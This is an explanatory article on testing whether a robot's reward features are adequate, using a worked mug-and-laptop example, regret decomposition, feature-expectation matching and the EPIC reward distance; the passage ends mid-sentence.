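# How to measure whether a set of reward features is adequate for a robot task

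## What makes a set of reward features adequate for a task?

A robot that plans or learns its own behaviour needs a way to tell good behaviour from bad. This is usually a reward function, which assigns a number to what the robot does at each moment. The robot looks for the behaviour with the highest total. Engineers usually pick a handful of measurable quantities, called features, such as the length of a path or the distance to a person, and define the reward as a weighted sum of them. They seldom define it directly in terms of joint angles or camera pixels.

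The choice of features comes before the choice of weights and limits which behaviours the weights can reward. If no feature detects that the arm is passing over a laptop, no weighting will make the robot avoid the laptop, except by luck. A feature that correlated with success only by chance during training can do as much harm. Both mistakes are easy to miss until the robot has optimised its reward on a real table. This is why researchers are interested in offline tests, which check a feature set on recorded or simulated data before anyone deploys a policy.

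### Rewards, features and weights

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Following it produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, whose return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

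R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The value of a policy is its expected return, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

A linear reward has the form R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a), or w·φ, where φ is the feature set and w the weights. The return of a trajectory τ is w·φ(τ), where φ(τ) contains the total of each feature along the trajectory. The value of a policy π is w·μ(π), where μ(π) contains the expected feature totals. Two policies with the same expected feature totals therefore have the same value under every w, even if a person would judge them differently.

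A linear reward is less restrictive than it looks, because the nonlinearity can go into the features. If discomfort grows with the square of speed, the designer can make squared speed a feature. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend the linear form on this ground, following an argument that Ng and Russell made in 2000. The defence is fair, but it makes the choice of features critical. That choice still matters with a more powerful way of combining features. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that a finite feature set limits which rewards can be learned, whether a weighted sum or a neural network combines the features.

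### A mug, a laptop and four paths

Bobu and colleagues illustrate their work with a robot arm that carries a cup near a laptop, while a person hopes that no liquid ends up on the keyboard. A version small enough to check by hand has only four paths. The person wants a short path and cares five times as much about each step that the mug spends over the laptop as about each unit of length. Without discounting, the true return is

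−(length) − 5(steps over the laptop).

In the training layout the laptop stands on the right of the table. In the deployment layout someone has moved it to the left.

| Path | Length | Side | Steps over laptop, training | True return, training | Steps over laptop, deployment | True return, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | right | 2 | −14 | 0 | −4 |
| b | 6 | left | 0 | −6 | 2 | −16 |
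| c | 8 | left | 0 | −8 | 2 | −18 |
| d | 7 | right | 2 | −17 | 0 | −7 |

The best path is b in training and a in deployment. The three candidate feature sets are {length}, {length, right side} and {length, steps over laptop}. The feature "right side" equals 1 for a path on the right of the table and 0 for a path on the left.

The set {length, right side} has no laptop feature, yet the reward −(length) − 10(right side) gives −14, −6, −8 and −17 on the four paths, exactly the true returns in training. They match because every path on the right in the training layout spends two steps over the laptop, so a penalty of 10 for the right side equals a penalty of 5 per step over the laptop. When the laptop moves, the formula still gives the same four values, so the robot takes path b and carries the coffee over the laptop. Its true return is −16, while the best available return is −4, so its policy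 regret is 12.

### How data set the weights

People can rarely write down w, so learning methods infer it from what people do or say. One source is demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from a common model in which a person produces better trajectories more often, but not always:

P(τ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ(τ)).

A large β describes a careful demonstrator, and β = 0 describes one who moves at random. The learner picks the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, one of the methods in Arora and Doshi's survey, is a related method. It finds the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrator's average feature totals and is otherwise as random as possible, and solving this problem gives the weights. The demonstrations enter the calculation only as totals of the chosen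 features, so anything the features omit cannot affect what is learned.

The other common source is preferences: a person looks at two trajectories and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference in return into a probability,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(w·φ(A)) / [exp(w·φ(A)) + exp(w·φ(B))] = σ(w·φ(A) − w·φ(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In the training layout path b beats path c by 2, so the model expects a person to choose b about 88% of the time. Path b beats path a by 8, and the probability rises above 99.9%. The learner fits w by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the sum over all pairs of −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)], where y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B.

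In the mug example, the true reward and −(length) − 10(right side) agree on all four training paths, so they assign the same probability to every possible answer about any pair of those paths. Collecting more comparisons of these paths therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards.

### What a set can express and what the data teach

Whether a set of reward features is adequate for a task depends on whether any weights on those features can yield good behaviour, and whether the available data will lead to such weights. If no such weights exist, the task needs new features. If they exist but the data don't lead to them, better data may be enough.

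For {length}, expression already fails in the training layout because no weight makes path b the only best path. A negative weight makes the robot take path a, a positive weight makes it take path c, and a zero weight leaves all four paths tied. For {length, steps over laptop}, any weights work in both layouts as long as they penalise length and penalise each step over the laptop more. The true laptop penalty is 5 times the length penalty, but 1.5 times also works. A feature set can therefore support the right behaviour without anyone recovering the true reward exactly.

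Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, put a number on what a set cannot express. They assume a true reward w*·φ, with w* scaled to length 1, and a learner who observes only Aφ, where the matrix A may simply delete some of the features. Their "teaching risk" is

ρ = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

ρ measures how much of the true weight vector lies in directions invisible to the learner. It ranges from 0, when the learner sees everything that matters, to 1, when it sees nothing that matters. For the mug and the set {length}, w* is (−1, −5)/√26 and the invisible direction is steps over the laptop, so ρ = 5/√26, or about 0.98. This value depends on the units in which the designer measures each feature. If the learner matches the teacher's visible feature totals exactly, their true performance differs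 by at most ρ times the distance between their full feature totals.

They also prove a stronger result under a technical assumption about the shape of the set of achievable feature totals. Whenever ρ is above zero, the truly best policy is suboptimal under any weights the learner could put on the visible features. Four discrete paths do not satisfy that assumption, so the visible features can still select the best path by chance. In the deployment layout, the shortest path happens to be the best one, and a negative weight on {length} selects it.

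Perfect demonstrations do not make up for missing features. Haug and colleagues give the example of a corridor of five cells with true rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner whose only feature marks the middle cell. An ideal teacher walks to the right end and shuttles between the two best cells. A learner that walks to the left end and shuttles between the two worst cells visits the middle cell exactly as often, so it matches the teacher perfectly on the only feature it has.

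Learning can fail even with the right features. Merker and colleagues describe a person who demonstrates how to carry a coffee cup and concentrates on keeping it upright, so the cup passes the laptop at widely varying distances. The feature set includes the distance to the laptop, and the person cares about it. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own β, which measures how much attention the demonstrator paid to it. Only the product of β and the feature's weight affects the demonstrations. If that product is near zero, nobody can tell from the data whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or was concentrating on the cup.

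A study with 12 participants and a real robot arm held the features constant and varied only how the robot asked for more demonstrations. The normalised true reward of the trajectories the robot selected rose by 0.021 on average when it named the neglected feature, and fell by 0.018 when it only asked for more. The sample is small, and the gain came with a weighting scheme that assumed people had attended to the named feature. Still, the robot improved the reward by asking a better question, without changing its features.

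*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, makes the diagnosis more systematic. Its method sorts candidate features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. Before asking the person to compare trajectories, the robot keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, resets its beliefs about the poorly taught ones and pushes the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero. In simulation, this starting point beat the standard one by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. The method assumes that the candidate set already contains every feature that matters.

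A single score for the final reward function does not separate failures in the features from failures in the learned weights. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a two-stage method in which language models write the features, then a learner fits weights to preferences over invented feature totals. In one test, a language model labelled the preferences from a detailed description of the true reward. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards over trajectories was 0.84 on an insulin-dosing task but 0.20 on a highway-traffic task, where the standard error was as large as the correlation. The low correlation alone does not show whether the features could not express the traffic objective or the preferences did not determine the weights well enough.

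### Three ways for a feature set to be wrong

A *missing feature* is a quantity that the true reward depends on but the feature set cannot express. The number of steps over the laptop is missing from both {length} and {length, right side}, although the training layout hides the omission in the second case.

A *spurious feature*, such as "right side", correlates with the true reward in the training data, but the true reward does not depend on it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must pick up a box large enough for toys. In every training comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward that depends only on colour has zero training error. With that reward, the robot may choose a small red box over a large blue one.

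In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) found the same confusion in a setting very close to the mug example. They trained several models to avoid a laptop with a cup next to it, using traces in which a person moves the robot arm away. Every model learned to penalise the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than the laptop itself. When the traces changed the laptop's position instead of the robot's motion, one of the models trained on them learned something close to the true reward. The researchers generated the traces themselves, so how ordinary users would fare is unknown.

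Adding the right feature does not make a spurious one harmless. Put length, right side and steps over the laptop into one set, and consider the rewards

−(length) − 5s(steps over laptop) − 10(1 − s)(right side),

where s is the share of the penalty that rests on the laptop. In the training layout every value of s reproduces the true return. After the laptop moves, path a scores −4 − 10(1 − s) and path b scores −6 − 10s, so the robot takes the correct path only if s exceeds 0.4. No training comparison bears on s at all. Some incidental property of the learning algorithm, such as its starting point or its preference for small weights, settles the matter.

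A *relevant quantity in the wrong form* is harder to spot, because the list of features looks complete. Suppose the robot measures the mug's sideways offset x from the centre of the laptop, positive to the right and negative to the left. If a person wants the mug well clear of the laptop on either side, the reward needs |x|. A weight on x that rewards an offset of 30 centimetres to the right penalises the same offset to the left by the same amount. Strictly speaking, |x| is a missing feature of the linear reward, but the case has a separate name because the designer can repair it by transforming a measurement that the robot already takes. A neural network with x as its input could also learn |x|, given enough data, whereas no network can work out steps over the laptop from length alone.

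Language models that write reward code make this kind of error too. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes one that wrote a reward for a simulated walker. The reward used the right three quantities (forward velocity, uprightness and torso height) but combined them badly. The walker lost reward if its speed went above 1 m/s or its torso rose above 1.2 m, although the task allows both.

Conditional preferences cause a similar problem. Ngui and colleagues also tested a preference for avoiding the laptop only if the cup is open. A weighted sum of "over the laptop" and "cup is open" adds the same penalty for crossing the laptop whether the cup is open or closed, so the designer has to supply the product of the two as another feature.

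### Adequate for which situations?

Whether a feature set is adequate depends on the situations in which the robot will act. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a designer, Alice, who considers only terrain without lava and leaves lava out of her reward. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on that terrain, so the robot's behaviour there doesn't reveal the omission. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives a more everyday example of a self-driving car whose designer worked out the reward in clear weather.

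In the mug task, the feature set {length, right side} is adequate for either layout alone but not for a robot that will encounter both. Let p be the penalty per unit of length and q the penalty for the right side. In training, where the laptop is on the right, path b must beat the longer path c, which requires p > 0. It must also beat path a, which requires 6p < 4p + q, or q > 2p. In deployment, where the laptop is on the left, path a must beat path b, which requires q < 2p. Each layout has suitable weights, but no single pair satisfies both conditions on q.

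## How much worse does the robot do when it acts on the learned weights?

No weights on {length, right side} suit both layouts. Whether this matters depends on how much reward the robot loses by acting on the weights it has learned. In a simulator, researchers know the true reward, so they can measure the loss directly by letting the robot optimise the learned reward and then scoring its behaviour under the true one.

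### From weights to regret

A researcher first fits weights to demonstrations or preferences and optimises a policy for the recovered reward. The researcher then runs that policy, adds up the true reward it earns, and subtracts the total from the best achievable one. Each run of the policy is a rollout. If J(π) is the true value of a policy π, π* is the truly best policy and π̂ is the policy that the optimiser returned, then

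policy regret = J(π*) − J(π̂).

Regret has the units of the true reward, so a regret of 12 may be trivial on one task and disastrous on another. Dividing regret by the gap between the true returns of the best and worst policies gives a number from 0 to 1. In the deployment layout, the true returns of the four paths run from −18 to −4, so a regret of 12 becomes 12/14, or about 0.86. Some researchers use a random policy instead of the worst one.

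In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues evaluated their robot arm with a measure that takes less computation because it needs no policy optimisation. They took the k test trajectories that the recovered reward scored highest, averaged their true reward, and normalised the average by the range of true rewards in the test set. Optimisation failures therefore can't affect the result. However, the measure covers only recorded trajectories, so it misses any bad behaviour that would earn a high recovered reward but is absent from the recordings.

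The best achievable score is often unknown, even in a simulator. Researchers usually substitute the score of a policy trained on the true reward, though that policy may be far from perfect. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes rewards that vision-language models produce for simulated manipulation tasks. Refining a robot policy with the simulator's own reward gave a success rate of 60.69%, and refining it with the sum of three learned rewards gave 55.31%. The gap of about 5 points between these results is a better estimate of how much the learned reward lowered the success rate than the 45-point gap between the sum's result and perfect success. The sum also did worse than each of the three learned rewards alone, so adding useful rewards together doesn't guarantee a better one.

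### Three sources of loss

Regret can come from the features, the weights or the optimiser. Let π_w be the best policy for weights w, and let ŵ be the fitted weights. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − max_w J(π_w)] + [max_w J(π_w) − J(π_ŵ)] + [J(π_ŵ) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is the loss that remains even with the best weights for these features. The second is the further loss from learning the wrong weights. The third is the loss from optimising the recovered reward badly. Only the third can be negative, because a poor optimiser sometimes finds a policy that is worse under the recovered reward but better under the true one.

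The mug task is small enough to compute the first two terms exactly. Suppose a person compares all six pairs of training paths and always picks the truly better one. The better path is longer in three pairs, by 1, 2 and 4 units, and shorter in the other three, by 1, 2 and 3 units. These differences nearly cancel, so the Bradley-Terry weight on {length} is small and positive, about 0.06. The robot therefore takes the longest path, c, in both layouts.

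| Recovered reward | Path in training | Path in deployment | Regret in training | Regret in deployment | Average regret | Lowest average for any weights on the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06(length) | c | c | 2 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| −(length) − 10(right side) | b | b | 0 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| −(length) − 5(steps over laptop) | b | a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The features in the first two rows have the same values wherever the laptop is, so any weights on them send the robot down the same path in both layouts. The best single path is a, with a regret of 8 in training and 0 in deployment, so no weights on {length, right side} can bring the average regret below 4. The same lower bound applies to {length}, and its fitted weight adds another 4. For {length, right side}, the fitted weights add 2.

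Better training data from the first layout wouldn't remove those 2 points. Under the weights with the lowest average regret, the robot takes path a, which is the third-best path in training, so those weights don't match the person's answers there. With the feature set {length, steps over laptop}, any weights that reproduce all six answers also give zero regret in deployment.

The split between the first two terms depends on which layouts are tested, so regret should be reported along with the layouts used to measure it. In the training layout alone, the regret of 2 for {length} comes entirely from the feature set, since no nonzero weight does better. In the deployment layout alone, a negative weight would select the best path, so the entire regret of 14 comes from the learned weight.

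Similar splits exist for rewards that a neural network computes from features it has learned. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates such rewards by the true reward of the policy they produce, rather than by their prediction error on the original data. Its regret bound has separate terms for learning error, truncation, and a mismatch in temperature, which controls how strongly the policy favours high reward. The analysis assumes Gaussian inputs and a reward that depends on a single direction in the input space, a much simpler setting than a robot arm task.

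### Matching the expert's feature totals

A robot can sometimes have low regret without the right weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the classic argument for this. It rests on the expected feature totals μ(π), which they call feature expectations. If the true reward is w*·φ, the true difference between the robot's policy π and the expert's policy π_E is

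|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖₂.

Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, so ‖w*‖₂ is at most 1. A robot whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's therefore loses at most ε for any such w*.

Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, optimises a new policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops once the margin is ε or less. Some mixture of the listed policies then has feature expectations within ε of the expert's, and the robot draws one policy from that mixture at the start of each run. The weights found in each round need not resemble the true ones. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, still presents the result as a reason to match feature expectations instead of recovering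 the true reward.

Abbeel and Ng also give a number of demonstrations that is enough for the guarantee:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features and δ the acceptable probability of failure. With three features, γ = 0.9 and a 5% chance of failure, about 2,900 demonstrations suffice to come within a tenth of the largest possible return. The formula grows slightly faster than the number of features, so each extra candidate feature has a price even if it turns out to be irrelevant.

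The guarantee compares the robot with the expert, so it bounds regret only as far as the expert is close to optimal. It also requires the true reward to be linear in the chosen features. Suppose that in the training layout the expert takes path b, which has length 6, and length is the only feature. A robot that takes path a or path c with equal probability also has an expected length of 6, so it matches the expert on that feature, like the learner in Haug and colleagues' corridor. But its expected true return is −11, compared with −6 for the expert, because half of its runs carry the mug over the laptop.

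Abbeel and Ng do allow for a true reward of the form w*·φ(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is the residual, the part of the reward that the features leave out in state s. The extra loss then grows at most in proportion to the largest residual. This bound is useful when the features omit something minor. In the mug task, the residual is 5 for each step over the laptop, five times the penalty for a unit of length, so the bound is too loose to rule out the coin toss.

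The units of the features also matter. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) gives an example where a policy stays within ε of the expert's feature expectations but performs arbitrarily badly relative to the expert, because the features are not scaled the way the algorithm assumes. Suppose a designer counts steps over the laptop in hundreds. Two steps then give a mismatch of only 0.02, but the true weight becomes −500, so the loss is still 10.

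Newer work still commonly assumes linearity. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the total regret of its repair method over T rounds grows only as fast as √T, under conditions that include a true return linear in the trajectory features. A designer who suspects a missing feature can't rely on such a guarantee, because it assumes that the features are sufficient to express the true return.

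### When rollouts mislead

Testing a recovered reward with rollouts can give the wrong result even when the true reward is known. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of error. A correct reward can fail the test because the learning algorithm doesn't optimise it (a false negative), and a wrong reward can pass because the mistake doesn't show up in the test environment (a false positive).

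The paper's example of a false positive has three states, A, B and C. The person ranks them in that order, but the recovered reward ranks them A, C, B. The robot goes to A and looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Similarly, the reward −(length) − 10(right side) passes in the training layout because its error doesn't change which path ranks highest.

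Chance events can expose such errors. In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards that have the same best policy when every move succeeds, so a rollout without slipping would not reveal the difference. One reward has a "cliff" with a penalty of 4. When the robot may slip sideways, the best policy for that reward takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to stay clear of the cliff, and the two rewards lead to different behaviour.

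The result also depends on which policy the researcher tests. Gleave and colleagues trained rewards for a task in which a point must get round a wall to reach a goal. One of their methods, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a policy and a reward together. The policies from two versions of it had average true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. If the researchers had tested only those policies, both rewards would have looked adequate. When they trained new policies from scratch on the same two rewards, the returns fell to −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently reasonable along the original policies' routes but poor elsewhere, where a new learner has to explore.

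Retraining in a changed environment catches more of these cases. When the wall was moved, policies trained on the two adversarial rewards failed again, with returns of −22.7 and −29.0, while a policy trained on a reward learned from preferences still got −5.04. But the test covers only changes that somebody thinks to make, and each change requires another round of training.

Rollouts also have an advantage, because an optimiser searches for high reward and can find errors that rarely appear in recorded data. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that equals the true one except near an out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on it averaged −30.4. They propose comparing reward functions directly, using a distance that also gives an upper bound on regret.

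### Is the reward or the optimiser at fault?

When a robot performs badly, an engineer can run a simple check of whether the optimiser or the reward is at fault before redesigning the features. Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls it the Optimization Verification test and illustrates it with a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off but lands more roughly than a human pilot does. The engineer computes the recovered reward of both trajectories. If the human's trajectory scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and the optimiser has failed to find a better trajectory. If it scores the same or lower, the reward is at fault.

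The better trajectory need not be optimal or have a numerical score. Engineers can therefore use the check on a real robot whose true reward is unknown, provided that a person can say which of two trajectories is better. Before this check, Ng asks in his lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning* whether the policy flies well in simulation but badly in reality. If it does, the engineer should repair the simulator.

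With the weight of 0.06 on {length} in the training layout, path c scores about 0.46 and path b about 0.34. Since b is actually better, the error is in the reward. The test doesn't show whether a feature is missing or the weight is bad, so the engineer still has to find out which to fix.

Passing Ng's test is weaker evidence about a reward than failing it. Suppose the recovered reward is −(length) − 10(right side) in the deployment layout, a weak optimiser returns path d, and a person demonstrates path a. The recovered reward is −14 for a and −17 for d, so by the test the optimiser is at fault. When someone fixes the optimiser, the robot switches to path b, and its true return drops from −7 to −16. The test missed the error in the reward because it compared only a and d, which the reward ranks correctly.

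### Comparing feature sets by regret

Researchers who select features automatically use the same procedure to compare whole feature sets. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) start with every state variable and every product of two state variables as candidates. They estimate the log probability of each demonstration and use it in place of the unknown return, because an expert's better trajectories are more probable under the maximum-entropy model. They keep the features whose totals over each demonstration correlate most strongly with this log probability, then fit weights, train a policy and score it under the true reward.

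| Feature set | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.78 | 8.4 | −500 |
| Random subset | −846.87 | 8.41 | −499.83 |
| Hand-picked | −214.13 | 92.86 | −500 |
| All candidates | −220.81 | 114.71 | −132.32 |
| Selected by correlation | −216.84 | 454.9 | −134.64 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −156.99 | 500 | −73.50 |

In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the regret against the benchmark is about 45 for the selected features and 385 for all the candidate features. The full set includes every selected feature, so its best weights can't be worse. Apart from noise in the ten test runs, the extra 340 points must therefore come from learning the weights or optimising the policy. Baimukashev and colleagues suspect that noise and spurious correlations are the cause. The same argument can't be made for the hand-picked set, whose regret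 could come from a missing feature, bad weights or both.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that unselective features were similarly harmful when they learned rewards from imagined trajectories. Results were substantially worse when they built the trajectories from raw observations instead of features designed by a language model. They chose questions about pairs of trajectories on which the candidate rewards disagreed, and with raw observations much of that disagreement concerned irrelevant variables.

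Selecting features by correlation can miss a feature that matters for safety. If an expert never carries the mug over the laptop, the number of steps over the laptop is zero in every demonstration. A feature that never varies can't correlate with anything, so the method would discard the one feature the robot needs. A successor paper, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), adds non-expert trajectories with low assigned probabilities to the selection data. The aim is to reduce overfitting, but this could also let the method keep such a feature if some of the added trajectories cross the laptop.

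That paper also reports results on simulated robots that run and hop. The selected features gave a return 19% below the expert's on HalfCheetah and about 27% below on Hopper and Walker2d. On Ant, the learner scored 2,236 and the expert 1,970, so the regret was negative, but both standard deviations were almost 1,000. The expert was a policy trained on the true reward, and its score was evidently not the highest possible. With spreads that wide, ranking feature sets on Ant needs many more runs than the ten for each of three seeds used here.

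### Choosing a reward from logged data

Rollouts on real robots are expensive or dangerous. Off-policy evaluation avoids new rollouts by estimating a new policy's return from data that an old policy collected. Importance sampling, for example, gives more weight to logged actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one did. Fitted Q-evaluation uses the log to learn to predict the future return of each action.

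*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) uses these estimates to choose between candidate rewards. It takes one policy known to be good and one known to be bad, estimates the return of each under every candidate, and standardises the returns. The stated rule is to pick the candidate with the widest gap between the two standardised returns.

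The estimates are rough. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, fitted Q-evaluation ranked the policies correctly within each of two groups of three, but across all six it swapped the best two and the worst two. The approach makes more sense when the reward stays fixed. Singh and colleagues compared three sets of inputs to the policy under a single reward, and the estimated ranking matched that of the actual scores, which were 231, 94 and −15.

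When each candidate supplies its own reward, the returns can't be compared across candidates. In the mug task's training layout, suppose the good policy chooses evenly between paths b and c, and the bad policy between a and d. Standardising the four true returns together gives a gap of 1.92 between the two policies. A reward that only penalises the right side gives a gap of 2, because it assigns one value to both good paths and another to both bad ones. Picking the candidate with the widest gap would therefore select the purely spurious reward over the true one.

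The published results aren't reassuring either. The Lunar Lander gaps are around 10⁻¹⁶, the size of rounding error, as expected if the researchers standardised each policy's returns separately. They chose the original reward there based on a different measure, the divergence between the two distributions of returns. They also tested three rewards on a NASA simulation in which an agent helps a person with several tasks at once. Under the rule, they should have picked the reward with a gap of 2.17, but they picked one with a gap of 2.14 and higher divergences. A later study with 19 participants compared agents trained on the chosen reward with a rule-based agent, but it included no agent trained on a different reward, so it can't show that the choice was right.

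The sign of the gap is still informative, since a reward that ranks the bad policy above the good one is wrong about that pair. With the laptop on the left, path a is good and path c is bad, but the reward −(length) − 10(right side) scores path a at −14 and path c at −8, so it ranks them in the wrong order. This check catches the error only if someone thinks to move the laptop.

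## How can a recovered reward be compared with the true one without training a policy?

Measuring regret requires training a policy for each recovered reward, and another for each change of layout. A researcher who knows the true reward can avoid this training by comparing the recovered reward with it directly. The comparison gives a reward distance, a number that should be small when optimising either reward would lead to similar behaviour.

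### Why plain subtraction fails

The obvious measure, the average squared difference between the two rewards over many transitions, can be badly misleading because it depends on scale. A transition consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s', and its reward is R(s, a, s'). Doubling the true reward for the mug task changes the return of path a by 14 in the training layout, but the robot behaves exactly as before. The opposite error, a small difference between rewards that favor different behavior, is worse. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a tiny positive number and by the corresponding negative number gives two rewards that are almost equal numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders.

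Potential shaping causes another problem. Designers often add a bonus for progress to make learning faster. If Φ(s) is any function of the state, the shaped reward is

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The terms that shaping adds cancel in pairs along a trajectory, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term vanishes over a long discounted run, and the second depends only on the robot's starting state. Shaping therefore can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 and also showed that any other additive change alters the optimal policies for some reward and some dynamics.

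A useful distance should therefore be zero whenever one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues built their distance, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), to meet this requirement. It has two steps. The first, canonicalisation, converts each reward into a standard form in which shaping has disappeared:

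C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γE[R(S, A, S')].

Here S and S' are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. The formula uses average rewards to cancel the potentials of s and s'. Raising Φ(s) lowers the reward for leaving s and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The second term cancels Φ(s') in the same way, and the last term removes a constant.

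Two states and one action are enough to check this. Let the true reward be zero everywhere, γ = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 4, and sample both states equally often. Shaping alone then produces these rewards:

| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| State 2 | −4 | −2 | −3 |

The shaped reward for moving from state 1 to state 2 is 2. The average reward for leaving state 2 is −3, the average for leaving state 1 is 1, and the overall average is −1. The canonical value is therefore 2 + 0.5(−3) − 1 − 0.5(−1) = 0, the same as for the unshaped reward.

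The second step removes the scale. The researcher samples transitions from a coverage distribution, computes both canonical rewards on each one, and takes their Pearson correlation ρ. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues first tested EPIC on rewards whose relationship they knew. In a task where a point accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin, EPIC put a sparse reward and its shaped version less than 0.001 apart. Another method, which uses gradient descent to search for the closest equivalent reward, put one such pair 0.58 apart because the search didn't find that reward. EPIC also gave a distance of 0.27 between the two grid-world rewards that lead to different behaviour only when the robot may slip towards the cliff.

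They then compared learned rewards with the true one in the maze task. Using transitions from a random policy, the reward learned from numerical labels was at a distance of 0.036 from the true reward, and the one learned from preferences was at 0.069. Policies trained on these two rewards averaged −5.47 and −5.57 respectively, and did nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward. The two adversarial rewards, whose newly trained policies had done far worse, had distances of 0.57 and 0.78. The same distances also separated good rewards from bad ones after the wall moved, although all the transitions came from the original maze.

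This test is coarse because it covers only four learned rewards, in two widely separated groups. Within the good group, the reward with the larger distance did better after the wall moved, at −5.04 against −6.30. EPIC is fast, though. A quick version made 25 comparisons on the point-on-a-line task in 17 seconds, whereas training policies for all the rewards with three seeds would have taken about four hours.

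### How much regret does a distance allow?

Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper bound on regret. For a true reward R and finite sets of states and actions,

policy regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ).

‖R‖₂ is the Euclidean norm of the true reward, the square root of the sum of its squared values. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the robot will do. The coverage distribution must give each transition at least 1/K of the probability it has under either of the two optimal policies at any time step. For example, if K is 10 and a policy is certain to make a particular transition at some time step, that transition must make up at least a tenth of the coverage distribution.

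The bound also applies to environments with different dynamics, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that occur there. But it assumes the optimiser finds the best policy for the recovered reward, so it does not cover losses from poor optimisation.

In practice the bound is very loose. If K = 10, the norm is 1, γ = 0.9 and D = 0.1, the bound on regret is 160. But a norm of 1 keeps each reward between −1 and 1, so every return lies between −10 and 10 and no policy can lose more than 20. In this example, the bound is informative only if D is below 0.0125. K is also likely to be much larger than 10. Sampling every combination of state, action and next state equally guarantees only that K is at most the number of combinations, which is 40,000 for a ten-by-ten grid with four actions.

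A narrower coverage distribution can make K smaller, but it may omit transitions on which the rewards disagree, in which case the distance won't reflect that disagreement. When Gleave and colleagues altered a reward near an out-of-the-way spot, the distance was negligible under one distribution and large under another. For the mug, the sample has to include layouts with the laptop on the left.

EPIC gives no lower bound on regret. In the mug task, the reward −(length) − 1.5(steps over laptop) has zero regret in both layouts even though its returns are not perfectly correlated with the true ones. A large EPIC distance is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the robot will fail.

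### The smallest distance a feature set can reach

So far the distance measures one recovered reward. It can also measure a whole feature set, because canonicalisation is linear. Every term in the formula is a reward or an average of rewards, so

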